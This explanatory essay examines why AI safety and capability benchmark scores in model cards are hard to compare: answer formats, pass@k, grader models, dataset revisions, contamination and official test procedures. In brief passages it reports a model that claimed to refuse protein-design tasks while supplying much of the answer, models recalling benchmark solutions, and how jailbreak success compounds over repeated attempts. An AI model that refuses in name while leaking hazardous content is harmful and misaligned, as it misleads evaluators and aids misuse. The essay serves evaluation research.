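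Reed and colleagues suggest that the single-answer version may have been saturated, so better models could no longer score higher on it. For scores to stop rising at 59%, many of the remaining questions would have to be faulty or unanswerable in that format. Chance may also have contributed to the equal scores. With 350 questions, the 95% interval for the difference between two scores of 59% is about seven points either way if the samples are treated as unrelated, so o3 could have been several points better on the easier version too. The nine-point gap in the harder format is about 2.3 standard errors, which chance alone would seldom produce. The comparison doesn't perfectly isolate the effect of format, because OpenAI used an early version of the test with slightly different questions.

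Human scores also depend on the format. OpenAI gives an average human score of 40% for its version. xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) gives a human baseline of 22% and a model score of 54%, but describes the test only as "multiple-choice". According to Reed and colleagues, SecureBio's human baseline comes from the multiple-response format. If xAI used single-answer questions, its model took an easier test than the people it was compared with.

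SpaceXAI's *Grok 4.6 Model Card*, for a later model in the same series, reports 67.4% on VCT. It labels the metric "accuracy" but doesn't give the answer format, number of questions or human score. SecureBio measured 52.0% for a pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in April 2026, its highest recorded VCT score at the time. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* gives about 54% for the next OpenAI flagship, tested without OpenAI's Codex harness. Grok 4.6 may be far better at virology than both, or SpaceXAI may have used an easier format. Readers need to know which, because SpaceXAI uses VCT to judge whether the model has crossed a safety threshold.

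A change of format causes much less trouble when the developer labels it. ProtocolQA tests whether a model can find mistakes in laboratory procedures. OpenAI turned 108 multiple-choice questions from it into open-ended ones, and explained that this made the test harder and more realistic. xAI reports 79% for Grok 4.20 on a multiple-choice version, and SpaceXAI reports 79.6% for Grok 4.6 on an open-ended version. A reader who overlooked "open-ended" would conclude that the two models performed about equally well.

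*STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025), a proposed reporting standard for chemical and biological tests, asks developers to state the answer format and to acknowledge and justify any departure from the test designers' method. It warns that even "accuracy" can be too vague, because one scorer may require an exact match with the answer key and another may accept a near match.

### Several attempts at each task

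Some metrics give the model more than one attempt at each item. The most common is pass@k, the share of tasks that a model solves at least once in $k$ attempts. If the model has a probability $p$ of solving a task on each attempt, and the attempts are independent, the probability that it fails every time is $(1-p)^k$, so

$$\text{pass@}k = 1-(1-p)^k$$

A model that solves a task 30% of the time has an 83% chance ($1 - 0.7^5$) of solving it at least once in five attempts. A developer could truthfully report either number.

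The same formula applies to attacks on a model's safeguards. An attack that works 2% of the time has about an 87% chance ($1 - 0.98^{100}$) of working at least once in 100 independent attempts. The invented card's 2% failure rate doesn't show whether the model fails at random or always on the same prompts, and repeating a refused prompt would help an attacker only if it fails at random. A developer who wants to describe the risk from persistent attackers therefore has to measure success over repeated attempts.

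For the same reason, readers can't convert a benchmark's pass@k into a single-attempt score. OpenAI reports that o3 solved 59% of professional-level hacking challenges, given 12 attempts at each. Its success rate on a single attempt could be anywhere from about 7%, if every challenge were equally hard for the model, to 59%, if it always solved some challenges and never solved the others.

OpenAI made 16 attempts (rollouts) at each challenge and recorded pass@12 "over the best set of rollouts", which is ambiguous. Suppose the model succeeded in one of the 16 attempts. The usual estimate of pass@12 would be 75%, the chance that 12 attempts picked at random include the success. If "best set" instead means 12 attempts chosen to include the success, the challenge counts as fully solved and the metric is pass@16.

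Pass@k also differs from the best of several runs, although people may call both "best of five". If a model solves each of 50 tasks 30% of the time, the best of five complete runs will average about 38%, because the whole score comes from a single run. Pass@5 will average 83%, because it counts a task as solved if any of the five attempts succeeds.

The right metric depends on whether the user can recognise success. A hacker knows at once when an exploit has worked and can easily discard the failures. Someone with 12 suggested laboratory procedures may need weeks to find out which one is right. On hacking tests, a single-attempt score therefore makes a model look safer than it would be if used by a persistent attacker, and pass@k is closer to the real risk. On biology questions, pass@k may overstate how much a novice would gain.

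A single card can report several of these metrics. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), which compares developers' safety testing, describes one developer that reported pass@12 for hacking, consensus@32 for multiple-choice questions on biological risk, and often pass@1 for AI self-improvement.

Consensus@32 is a form of majority voting in which the model answers each question 32 times and only its most common answer counts. Unlike pass@k, it needs no answer key to pick the final answer, so an ordinary user could apply it. Voting raises the score on questions the model usually gets right and can lower it on others. For example, with two answer options and five votes, a 60% chance of being right becomes 68%, and a 40% chance becomes 32%.

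Majority voting caused a public dispute in February 2025, when xAI published a chart in which its Grok 3 models beat OpenAI's o3-mini-high on a mathematics competition. The Grok bars included scores from voting over 64 answers, but the chart left out the equivalent score for OpenAI's model. OpenAI employees objected because o3-mini-high had scored higher on first attempts. An xAI co-founder replied that OpenAI had published similarly misleading charts. The comparison was unfair even with the bars labelled, because the two companies' models had different numbers of attempts.

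### Which answers count

Behavioural tests can also be scored with different metrics. BBQ, a benchmark for social bias, includes ambiguous questions about two people where the text doesn't support choosing either one, so the correct answer is "unknown". OpenAI's o3 card reports accuracy on these questions and, among replies that named someone, the share that went against the stereotype. Multiplying the error rate by the share of errors that followed the stereotype gives a third metric, the rate of stereotyped answers across all ambiguous questions.

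| Metric on ambiguous BBQ questions | o3 | o4-mini | o1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy (higher is better) | 94% | 82% | 96% |
| Non-stereotyped share of replies that named someone (higher is better) | 25% | 26% | 5% |
| Stereotyped answers to all questions, calculated (lower is better) | 4.5% | 13.3% | 3.8% |

o1 is by far the worst of the three models on the second metric but the best on the other two. It seldom named anyone, but when it did, it nearly always followed the stereotype. OpenAI's summary that o3 performed about as well as o1 is fair for accuracy and for the overall rate of stereotyped answers. The second metric is also based on far fewer replies. In a test with 1,000 ambiguous questions, o1's 5% would come from 40 replies, only two of which would go against the stereotype.

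A score's denominator, such as all questions or only those attempted, can change which model ranks higher. On PersonQA, OpenAI's test of facts about people, o3 had an accuracy of 59% and a hallucination rate of 33%, against 47% and 16% for o1. OpenAI describes the test as measuring accuracy on attempted answers, but each model's two rates add up to less than 100%, which suggests that they are shares of all questions and that the models declined to answer the rest. If so, o3 got 64% of its attempted answers right and o1 got 75%, which puts o1 ahead on that measure.

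Refusals raise the same problem in tests of dangerous capability. If a model refuses 35 of 100 questions and gets 42 of the others right, it scores 42% when refusals count as wrong and 65% when they are left out. SecureBio reports "refusal-corrected" scores, which cover only the questions a model answered, and flags models that refused many. A corrected score can be weak evidence when the model answered few questions. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 refused more than 90% of SecureBio's test on human pathogens, so its high corrected score comes from less than a tenth of the questions, and those may be the easier or more innocuous ones.

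A model can say it refuses and still give away much of the answer. On SecureBio's protein-design tasks, the pre-release GPT-5.5 often said it couldn't help and then suggested an alternative that contained much of the solution. On one task it made a refusal statement in every run and still earned points. A scorer that looks for refusal phrases would record these replies as safe, while one that checks the content would record a partial success.

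### An audit of cybersecurity benchmarks

Harness settings can change scores even when the format and metric stay the same. Berriche, Shalby and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent*, measured these effects on eight cybersecurity benchmarks with 23 tasks and 48,662 questions. They tested ten models: two proprietary, four open-weight and four specialised in cybersecurity. They describe the score of model $m$ on benchmark $b$ as the output of a chain of steps:

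$$S_b(m) = A_b(E_b(I_b(m, P_b(D_b))))$$

Here $D$ is the dataset, $P$ turns its items into prompts, $I$ generates the model's replies, $E$ extracts and scores the answers, and $A$ combines the results. A change at any step can alter the score even if the model stays the same.

Berriche and colleagues first compared each benchmark's documentation with its released code on nine settings, such as the prompt template and the maximum reply length. Of the 72 combinations of benchmark and setting, the documentation left 36 undefined and conflicted with the released material on eight, so nobody could reproduce 61% of them from the documentation alone.

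They then varied one setting at a time where they could. To test a scoring rule, they rescored stored replies, which isolates the rule's effect exactly. To test a prompt or a generation setting, they had to collect new replies. They identified 15 kinds of failure and found at least two in every benchmark. These are some of the largest effects:

| What changed | Benchmark and model | Scores |
|---|---|---|
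| Replies end at the first line break, or run to completion | RedSage-Bench, Qwen3.6 | 0.0% or 85.9% |
| Maximum reply of 5 tokens, or 16 | SecEval, GPT-5.4 | 0.3% or 81.4% |
| Sampling settings from the released code, or from the paper | CyberMetric, Primus-Merged | 17.2% or 57.2% |
| Answer must match the key exactly, or only begin with it | RedSage-Bench, Primus-Merged | 0.3% or 80.0% |
| Unreadable answers count as wrong, or drop out | CTI-Bench root-cause task, Gemma-4 | 0.2% or 100.0% |

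Qwen3.6 reasons before it answers, so stopping at the first line break cut it off before it gave an answer. GPT-5.4 never received the SecEval questions because the hosting service rejected any token limit below 16. The harness graded the error messages as answers, and a few happened to contain the right letter. Gemma-4 gave only two readable answers to 1,000 questions, and both were correct. On CyberMetric, the prompt showed the answer format with the placeholder "X", which four of the ten models misinterpreted. One of them scored 1%, against a median of about 92% for the unaffected models.

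Most effects were much smaller than these. Among the models affected, the median effect of changing the answer extractor was 1.3 percentage points. Changing the style of prompt on one task, for example by adding worked examples or asking for step-by-step reasoning, had a median effect of 7 points and a maximum of 40. A typical score may therefore be only slightly off, but readers can't tell from a published percentage whether it is typical.

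Berriche and colleagues also built a harness that uses consistent settings wherever the benchmarks allow. With this harness, the ten models' average score rose on all eight benchmarks, by between 1.3 and 32.9 points. In a safety assessment, the lower original scores would have made the models look safer.

The rankings also changed, with nine of the ten models moving at least three places on at least one benchmark. On the security questions from MMLU, a broad knowledge test, the correlation between the old and new rankings was −0.47, and all four specialised models fell by three to seven places. This subset has only 100 questions, but resampling them showed that chance in question selection could not explain the larger shifts.

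The audit covers one field and does not measure how much scores vary when a model answers the same questions again. Its harness also involves debatable choices, such as giving no partial credit. On a CTI-Bench task on identifying who carried out an attack, Qwen3.6 scored 32% under strict marking and 62% when naming a related group also earned credit. Either rule is defensible if the developer states which one it used.

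### Reading an answer without asking for one

Even on a plain multiple-choice question, a tester has two main ways to obtain a model's answer. The tester can extract the letter from the model's written reply or compare the probabilities the model assigns to the options. Berriche and colleagues found that Gemma-4 scored 45.7% on RedSage-Bench from written replies and 86.6% from probabilities, while Qwen3.6 scored 85.9% from written replies and 59.2% from probabilities. The median difference between the methods was 2.8 points, and neither method consistently gave higher scores.

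This problem became widely known in 2023, when people noticed that Meta's LLaMA-65B had a much lower MMLU score on Hugging Face's leaderboard than in Meta's paper. Hugging Face compared the benchmark implementations used by three groups, all of which called their result an MMLU score. The original code compared the probabilities of the four answer letters, Stanford's version checked which token the model would produce next, and the leaderboard's version compared the probabilities of the full answers, including their text. LLaMA-65B scored about 64% under the first two and 49% under the third.

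### Room to think and tools to use

Newer models add another setting, the amount of reasoning they do before answering. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* plots performance across several levels of reasoning effort, which is more informative than a single point. For an August 2026 update to the model, OpenAI ran its safety tests, such as those for disallowed content, at the lowest reasoning settings available to users, and its capability tests at the highest. OpenAI said the lowest settings represent the vast majority of use. That is a sensible reason, but the refusal rates don't show how the model behaves at the effort level where it is most capable, the level a serious attacker would choose.

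The tools used with a model can also affect its score. SecureBio used OpenAI's Codex harness for its headline results on GPT-5.6 Sol, and a footnote gives the scores without it on three of the tests. On World-Class Bio, a test of rare expert knowledge, the score is about 68% either way, so readers can see that the harness made little difference there. The same report gives GPT-5.5 a score of about 59%, although SecureBio had measured 53.2% for a pre-release version in April. A later version of the model or different test settings could explain the increase. Comparing scores over time therefore requires a record of the settings, even when the tester and benchmark stay the same.

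### Who marks the answers

Another AI model now usually judges whether an open-ended reply is correct or harmful. Berriche and colleagues used GPT-5.4 as their judge. To check its verdicts, they had Claude Sonnet 4.6 re-mark the 437,508 stored replies from the nine other models. The two judges agreed on 99.6% of verdicts and ranked the models almost identically. GPT-5.4 scored its own replies only 0.22 points higher than Sonnet did, so any bias towards its own replies was slight.

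However, two judges can agree by making the same mistake, and most of the replies answered multiple-choice questions, which are easy to mark. The researchers therefore had two people label 120 replies chosen because they were hard to judge. GPT-5.4 was right on 113 of them (94.2%, 95% Wilson interval 88.4% to 97.1%). When it was wrong, it sometimes gave credit for an answer that the model had never settled on, and sometimes missed an answer that stray text had obscured.

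A judge's small error rates matter most when the measured behaviour is rare. Suppose a model complies with 2% of harmful requests, and a judge correctly labels 99% of harmful replies and 99% of harmless ones. The judge will flag about 3% of replies, and a third of those will be false alarms. The same judge would produce a failure rate of 1% for a model that never complied.

A lenient judge makes the opposite error and misses harmful replies. SpaceXAI reports that Grok 4.6 complied with 0.04% of its standard jailbreak attempts. A figure that low shows the judge raised hardly any false alarms, but it doesn't measure how many harmful replies the judge missed. To interpret the result, readers would need to know how often the judge recognised replies that human experts considered harmful.

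McCaslin and colleagues ask developers to name the model used as a judge, describe any changes made to it, and state whether and how closely its marks agreed with those of human experts or another judge. In its o3 card, OpenAI names an early version of o1 as the judge for long-form questions on biological threats and explains that it checked the marks against those of a biosecurity expert, but it gives no rate of agreement. xAI writes only that "a separate model" graded Grok 4.20's refusals. The judge's exact version matters because developers update hosted models, sometimes under the same name, and a new version may mark the same reply differently.

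### When the scoring rule changes

When a developer changes a scoring rule, even for good reasons, the new scores are no longer comparable with the old ones. xAI tested Grok 4.20 on a modified version of MASK, a benchmark that checks whether a model contradicts its own beliefs under pressure to lie, and reported a dishonesty rate of 27%. For Grok 4.6, SpaceXAI reported 1.9% on "MASK-Rectified", which no longer counts a reply as a lie if the model is obviously playing a role. Each card applies one rule to a different model, so a reader can't tell whether most of the apparent improvement came from the model or the rule.

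The new rule is reasonable in principle, since an actor reading a script isn't lying, but it gives the judge more discretion to decide when role-playing is obvious. SpaceXAI at least renamed the test, so readers can tell that something has changed, and the card reports a rate of 0.67% for the preceding model, Grok 4.5, under the same rule. By this measure, Grok 4.6 was almost three times as dishonest as Grok 4.5, although both rates are far below the 27%.

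Version numbers can serve as the same warning without a new name. Each task in EleutherAI's widely used open-source evaluation harness has a version number, which the maintainers raise when a change would make new scores incomparable with old ones. In the Grok 4.6 card, SpaceXAI gives version numbers for several benchmarks, including its internal hacking test, HackerBench v0.2, but not for VCT. The card also reports that Grok 4.6 scored 47.8% on an internal test called "Biosecurity VCT". That score covers both questions the model should answer and questions it should refuse, so "accuracy" there means something different from "accuracy" on the ordinary VCT.

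Developers who keep a model's raw replies can apply a new scoring rule to the old replies and publish both scores, as Berriche and colleagues did when they tested scoring rules. If xAI still has Grok 4.20's replies to the MASK questions, rescoring them would show how much of the fall from 27% to 1.9% came from the change of rule.

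## Which revision or subset of the dataset was used?

Old replies can be rescored only if the questions have stayed the same, and they often change. Maintainers edit benchmarks after release, and developers sometimes leave items out, usually without changing the benchmark's name in the model card. When a safety claim depends on a score falling below a threshold, editing the items can reverse the conclusion even if the model is the same.

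### Why benchmarks change after release

One reason is that the answer key contains mistakes. Suppose a share $e$ of the items have a wrong answer in the key, and a model can solve a share $p$ of all the items. Its score will be about

$$p(1-e)$$

because the scorer marks its correct answers to the faulty items as wrong. If 10% of the keys are wrong, a model that can solve 60% of the items scores 54%, and one that can solve 90% scores 81%. Suppose a developer treats any score below 55% as a sign that a dangerous capability is absent. The model that can solve 60% would pass on the faulty edition and fail on a corrected one.

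Error rates can be far higher than 10%. The research group Epoch AI maintains FrontierMath, a set of very hard and mostly unpublished mathematics problems. A May 2026 notice in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* said that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. A month later, according to the changelog in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026), 135 problems had been corrected and 12 removed, together 42% of the original set. The website Digital Applied (2026) reports that GPT-5.5's score on the hardest tier rose from roughly 35% to about 72.5%, while the ranking of models stayed similar.

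The corrections probably don't explain all of that rise. The hardest tier had 48 private problems, of which GPT-5.5 would have solved about 17. Epoch corrected 12 problems in that tier and removed seven. If GPT-5.5 had failed all 19 at first and then solved every corrected one, it would have reached 29 out of 41, or 71%. That is the most extreme case, so chance variation between runs or a change in settings may also have contributed. The stable ranking is reassuring for anyone comparing models, but it doesn't help anyone checking a model against a fixed safety threshold if every score has moved.

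Broken tasks lower scores, just as wrong answer keys do. If a coding task needs a network connection that the test environment lacks, even a perfect solution fails, and repairing the task raises scores. In August, Artificial Analysis (2026) adopted repaired tasks and a better grader for τ³-Banking, a test from the company Sierra, and scores rose slightly across the evaluations it had updated.

Leaked items raise scores. If a model has memorised the answers to 20% of the items and can solve half of the rest, it scores 60%. Removing the leaked items lowers its score to 50%.

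Maintainers also drop items that have become so easy that they no longer distinguish between models. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* describes a hard subset of CritPt, a set of research-level physics problems. The subset keeps 40 of the 70 problems and leaves out the 30 that seven leading models had solved in all five attempts. A model that solved those 30 and ten others would score 57% on the full set and 25% on the subset.

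One revision may combine several of these changes. For version 1.1 of its knowledge test AA-Omniscience, Artificial Analysis halved the number of questions to 3,000. It removed the easiest questions and the 600 it had published, added new ones and fixed faulty ones. Some of these changes raise scores and others lower them, so nobody can calculate a new score from an old one.

To compare an old model with a new one, a tester has to run both on the same version of the benchmark, but the developer may have withdrawn the old model by the time the new one is tested. Rescoring the old model's stored answers is enough only if the error was in the scoring, as it was for one of two faulty items that Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* records for January 2026.

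### Humanity's Last Exam, from 3,000 questions to 1,000

Humanity's Last Exam (HLE) is a set of hard academic questions from the Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit, and the data company Scale AI. *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) introduced it in January 2025. Its makers have revised it repeatedly, and a team at Alibaba has published its own revision, described in *HLE-Verified* (Zhai, Wang and colleagues, 2026).

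| Edition or subset | Date | Questions | Main difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| First release | January 2025 | 3,000 | |
| HLE-preview | Early 2025 | 2,700 | Fewer questions |
| Final edition | April 2025 | 2,500 | Errors and easily searched questions removed, some replacements added |
| Text-only subset used by Artificial Analysis | 2026 | 2,158 | No questions with images |
| HLE-Verified | February 2026 | 2,500 | 668 confirmed, 1,143 revised, 689 marked uncertain |
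| HLE-Diamond | 2026 | 1,000 | A refined selection by the original makers, half reasoning and half knowledge |

According to Scale AI's *Humanity's Last Exam*, the makers removed errors that the public had reported for a reward from the April 2025 edition. They also checked by hand each question that a model answered correctly only with web search, and removed those with answers that were easy to find online. Scale AI found that models scored about the same as before.

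Readers could still find discrepancies. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5 for developers* (2025) reports that GPT-5 scored 24.8% on HLE without tools. In a footnote, OpenAI attributes a small mismatch with an earlier post to "a former version of HLE". The footnote is helpful, but it doesn't identify either version.

HLE's selection process made wrong answer keys more likely. Several leading models had to answer an exact-answer question incorrectly before a human reviewer saw it, and 13,000 of more than 70,000 submissions passed that filter. A question with a wrong key passes easily because a model that answers it correctly is marked wrong. Zhai and colleagues corrected one such case, a question about a method in which a small model drafts text and a larger one accepts or rejects each word. If the same model does both, it should accept every word, but the key gave a lower acceptance rate because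 of tiny numerical differences between hardware operations.

Zhai and colleagues tested eight leading models on the original and the revised questions. Accuracy rose by 7 to 10 percentage points on average, and by 30 to 40 points on items where the original question or answer was wrong. If the whole gain came from those items, they would make up about 18% to 33% of the test. The figure of 668 confirmed items suggests a larger share of HLE is faulty, but about half of the remaining items had valid answers. Some of the revisions therefore probably affected only the worked explanations, which don't count towards a score.

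There are two reasons for caution about the size of the gain. The first is that leading models helped check the answers and leading models also took the revised test, so the new key could favour answers that models tend to give. Human experts made the final decisions, which reduces this risk but doesn't remove it. The second is that two of the eight models came from Alibaba.

Scores on HLE-Diamond can't be converted into scores on the older editions either. In June 2026 Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that Claude Fable 5 scored 53% on HLE, which is about 1,144 right and 1,014 wrong on the 2,158 text-only questions that Artificial Analysis uses. HLE-Diamond contains 728 questions without images. Even if their wording had not changed, Claude Fable 5 could in principle have got all of them right or all of them wrong. The other 272 questions have images, and Artificial Analysis counts them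 for every model, including models that can't see images.

Artificial Analysis' *Humanity's Last Exam Benchmark Leaderboard* describes a benchmark of 2,500 questions, but only the separate methodology page says how many questions were tested. Someone who reads only the leaderboard would assume that the 53% score covers image questions.

### The 23 tasks missing from GPT-5's score

SWE-bench Verified, a set of software-repair tasks, is a revision. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* explains that OpenAI and the benchmark's original creators selected 500 tasks that human reviewers had judged sound, to replace the older test set.

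In August 2025 OpenAI reported that GPT-5 solved 74.9% of SWE-bench Verified, but the score covers only 477 of the 500 tasks. OpenAI left out 23 because their solutions "did not reliably pass on our infrastructure", and listed them in a footnote. GPT-5 solved about 357 of the 477 tasks. Counting the omitted tasks as failures would lower the score to 71.4% (357 of 500), and counting them as successes would raise it to 76.0% (380 of 500). No whole number of tasks out of 477 rounds to 74.9%, so the published figure is probably an average over several runs.

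OpenAI's reason is fair, because if a known correct solution sometimes fails a task's tests, we learn little about a model when it fails that task. The practice was common. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* excludes 16 tasks for similar reasons, such as incompatible software versions or tests that need network access, and notes that Anthropic used 489 tasks for Claude Sonnet 3.7.

The objection to omitting the tasks is that they could be made to work. According to Epoch, Anthropic fixed the faulty tasks and used all 500 for later releases, and the benchmark's developers repaired many of them for the official leaderboard. A score that leaves tasks out isn't directly comparable with one on the full set. A rival that solved 73% of all 500 tasks would appear to be behind GPT-5, but would be ahead if OpenAI's missing tasks counted as failures. The 23 omitted tasks also aren't a random sample, since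 seven come from one project, the plotting library Matplotlib. The possible error is modest compared with the sampling error, which is about four points either way for a test of this size, but it can change the order of two models with close scores.

Publishing the list largely answers the objection, because anyone who has a rival's result for each task can recalculate the rival's score on the same 477 tasks. A reader who knew only that 23 tasks were missing couldn't do this.

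The cautious assumption about missing tasks depends on what the developer wants to show. A claim that GPT-5 is a better programmer than its rivals should hold at 71.4%, the score if every missing task counts as a failure. OpenAI also tracks progress in autonomous software engineering under its Preparedness Framework, its policy on dangerous capabilities. A claim that GPT-5's programming ability is too low to be dangerous should hold at 76.0%, which counts every missing task as a success.

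### Why OpenAI abandoned the benchmark in 2026

Six months later OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores altogether. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 tasks that its model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six software engineers reviewed each task. They found serious flaws in 59.4% of them, or 82 tasks:

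- In 49 tasks, the tests demanded particular implementation details and so rejected working solutions. One set of tests imported a function named `get_annotation`, a name that the task description never mentioned.
- In 26 tasks, the tests checked for features that the description had left out.
- The other seven had miscellaneous faults.

The auditors looked only at tasks that o3 struggled with, so 59.4% is not the error rate for the whole benchmark. But the 82 flawed tasks they found are 16.4% of the benchmark's 500. If those tasks are close to impossible without inside knowledge, a model that relies on the descriptions alone will have trouble scoring much above 84%. The best published score was already 80.9%.

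Some models had information about the tasks before they were tested on them. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. On one of them, its written reasoning included a parameter from the software's later release notes, which the tests required but the task description didn't specify. OpenAI then had GPT-5 prompt three models from different companies, for up to 15 turns per task, to test what they could recall. Each model reproduced the original human fix or exact details of the task description for some tasks.

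Evidence that a model recalls some tasks doesn't show how many points it gained from them. The 31 tasks are 6.2% of the benchmark, which is close to the six-point rise in the best score, from 74.9% to 80.9%, that OpenAI reports for the preceding six months. OpenAI's 2026 article quotes the 74.9% without mentioning the 23 missing tasks, which shows how easily a caveat in a footnote gets lost when someone repeats the score.

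OpenAI now recommends the public portion of SWE-bench Pro, a different benchmark on which it found fewer and milder signs of memorisation. A card that still relies on SWE-bench Verified should acknowledge the audit, because a model may fail a task for reasons unrelated to its ability or pass it from memory.

### How to identify a revision

A card can identify the items with a few short labels, each of which has a different weakness.

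- A version tag, such as v1.1, is easy to read, but it works only if the maintainers issue a new one whenever they change an item.
- A commit hash is a string of characters that version-control software calculates from a dataset's files and history. Any edit produces a new hash, so it identifies the dataset's state exactly, although it means nothing to a reader who can't look it up.
- A split name, such as "public" or "private", shows which portion the developer used but not which edition it came from.
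- An item count is a quick check that can miss large changes. The lower tiers of FrontierMath shrank only from 300 problems to 295 in June 2026, but Epoch had corrected 123 of the problems that remained.
- An access date records when the tester downloaded the items. It is useful when the maintainers publish no version numbers but do keep a history of changes.

Artificial Analysis gives the split, size and version when it describes its office automation test as a private 657-task split of AutomationBench dataset version 1.0.6. Epoch AI puts the date and split in the dataset's name, as in "frontiermath-2025-02-28-private". That set has 290 problems, while an earlier one from November 2024 has 180. When OpenAI's FrontierMath scores for o3 and o3-mini differed from Epoch's, Epoch listed different problem sets as one possible cause, along with a more powerful harness and more computation. If OpenAI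 had named its set, readers could have confirmed or ruled out the first cause immediately.

The revision (a commit hash) and the date are optional in a Hugging Face result file. If the date is missing, the site uses the time someone saved the file. Suppose a developer tested a model on HLE in March 2025 and uploaded the score in May, leaving both fields blank. The entry would appear to refer to the April edition of 2,500 questions, although the developer had used the older one.

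Safety tests have the same problem. LAB-Bench is a set of biology-research tests that developers use to assess biological weapons risk. The comparison by Reed and colleagues shows that Google DeepMind used three of its parts for Gemini 2.5 Pro, while Anthropic used those three and a fourth, on interpreting scientific figures, for Claude Opus 4. An average labelled "LAB-Bench" would have covered different skills in each report. Google DeepMind also used the early question set for the Virology Capabilities Test, as OpenAI did for o3. A developer may have to use an early version if the final one isn't ready, but readers who compare those scores with later ones need to know which version was used.

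### Public items and later models

Contamination occurs when a model's training data includes a benchmark's items or answers. A model can't have learned an item in training if its training data ends before the item became public. Once the item is online, people copy it, discuss it and post solutions, so each later model is more likely to have been trained on it. A high score on a public benchmark is therefore weaker evidence about a model trained in 2026 than about one trained before the benchmark came out.

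A benchmark's release date can be misleading because its material may be older. SWE-bench came out in 2023, but its tasks come from fixes that programmers had already made public. The answer to an unpublished question may also be public already. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* describes a problem that GPT-5.4 Pro was the first model to solve. The model appeared to have found a 2011 preprint, unknown to the problem's author, that let it skip much of the intended work.

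If a model can search the web during a test, the test date matters as well as the training cutoff. On FrontierCode 2.0, a coding benchmark, Artificial Analysis scores an attempt as zero if a scan of the model's actions shows that it looked up the solution.

A tester can look for contamination by comparing scores on items the developer could see with scores on items it couldn't, which is one purpose of hidden test sets. OpenAI funded FrontierMath and has access to most of it. On the lower tiers, GPT-5.4 Pro solved 52% of the problems for which OpenAI had the solutions and 42% of the rest. On the hardest tier, it solved 25% of the problems OpenAI had and 55% of those Epoch had held back. Neither difference was statistically significant, and they point in opposite directions, so there is no sign that access helped. But Epoch had held back only 20 problems in the hardest tier, too few to detect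 a small advantage.

Memorised answers raise a model's score on a test of dangerous capability, so contamination there makes the model look more dangerous. Contamination is a worse problem on refusal tests because it makes the model look safer. A model trained on published harmful prompts may learn to refuse those prompts without becoming any better at refusing new ones.

A card can state when the benchmark items became public, when the training data ends and how the developer tried to keep the items out of that data. One common method is to exclude files that contain a canary string, a unique sequence of characters that maintainers put in benchmark files so that copies can be found. A reworded copy may escape every filter, so the card can't prove that the model never saw the items. The card can also report whether the model could recite items from memory, as OpenAI did for SWE-bench Verified,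 and how the model scored on newer or unpublished items of the same kind.

The invented card's developer could add: "The 400 prompts have been public since March 2024, which is before our training data ends. We excluded files containing their canary string from training. The model also refused 46 of 50 newly written prompts." The difference between 49 and 46 could easily be due to chance, but readers would have evidence that the refusals are not limited to prompts the model may have seen.

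## How does an official result differ from a local run?

The invented card's developer chose the prompts, ran the test and published the score itself. When a benchmark's maintainers run a test, they can keep the items secret so nobody trains on them, give every model the same settings, cap the cost, check the logs for cheating, and publish scores the developer would rather leave out. Few maintainers do all of this. Even with these protections, an official score can understate what a model can do, or describe a version the public never receives.

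### How ARC Prize runs its tests

The ARC Prize Foundation has written unusually detailed rules for its ARC-AGI benchmarks. In the first two versions, a model sees a grid puzzle and has to return the right grid. The third, ARC-AGI-3, consists of small games without instructions, and the score depends on how many actions the model needs compared with a human. ARC Prize sorts its tasks by who can see them:

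- Public tasks are open to anyone, for practice and research.
- Semi-private tasks stay unpublished, but ARC Prize sends them over the internet to commercial models, so a model's provider could in principle record them.
- Private tasks go to a very small number of trusted parties. ARC Prize uses them to score its prize competition, in which programs run without internet access.

According to its technical report, *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), the ARC Prize Foundation publishes top scores only for the semi-private and private tasks. The foundation also checked that at least two members of the public could solve each ARC-AGI-2 task, which protects the benchmark against impossible tasks like those OpenAI found in SWE-bench Verified.

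ARC Prize's *Official Testing Policy* sets out how it tests a commercial model. The provider must first agree not to retain any of the data. ARC Prize then writes a configuration file with the model's name, reasoning level and token limit, and runs the model through an open-source harness. The model gets no web search or other tools unless the file lists them. ARC Prize publishes the model's answers to the public tasks, the costs and the score on each task, so outsiders can check everything except the results on the hidden tasks. It publishes the result within 30 days of the model's release, and sponsors can't delay publication.

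ARC Prize makes a single run rather than averaging several. The semi-private set for ARC-AGI-1 had 100 tasks in 2024, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024). An official score of 50% on 100 tasks has a 95% interval of about ten points either way, so official scores need intervals as much as local ones do.

Outside researchers can submit a method as a notebook of code. ARC Prize reads the code, swaps in the semi-private tasks and runs it for up to 12 hours. It accepts a new score only if the public and semi-private scores are within 10 percentage points of each other for ARC-AGI-1, 3 for ARC-AGI-2 and 15 for ARC-AGI-3. The three-point limit is very strict. If both sets had 120 tasks and a method had a 50% chance of solving each task, its two scores would differ by more than three points nearly two thirds of the time. Matching the two sets carefully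 would reduce that figure, but a legitimate method could still fail the check by chance.

ARC Prize also monitors the gap between public and semi-private scores for signs of leaks. Models tend to do better on public tasks, which they may have memorised, so if semi-private scores catch up, models may have been trained on those tasks too. This check stops working when models get nearly everything right. ARC Prize's *Results* lists many models at 98.5% on ARC-AGI-1, which leaves little room for a gap whether or not the tasks have leaked. The foundation's other defence is to release a new version of the benchmark roughly once a year.

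When ARC Prize launched its "Verified" programme, it explained that self-reported scores often differ in the choice of data and the prompting method, so they can't be compared fairly. Only scores from its own process on hidden tasks are labelled "Verified". A panel of academics reviews the method, though not each result. The same announcement welcomed five AI labs as donors, so ARC Prize takes money from companies whose models it tests. It takes sensible precautions: it discloses its donors, promises that they get no influence over testing, and requires staff with an interest in a lab to stay out of decisions about that lab.

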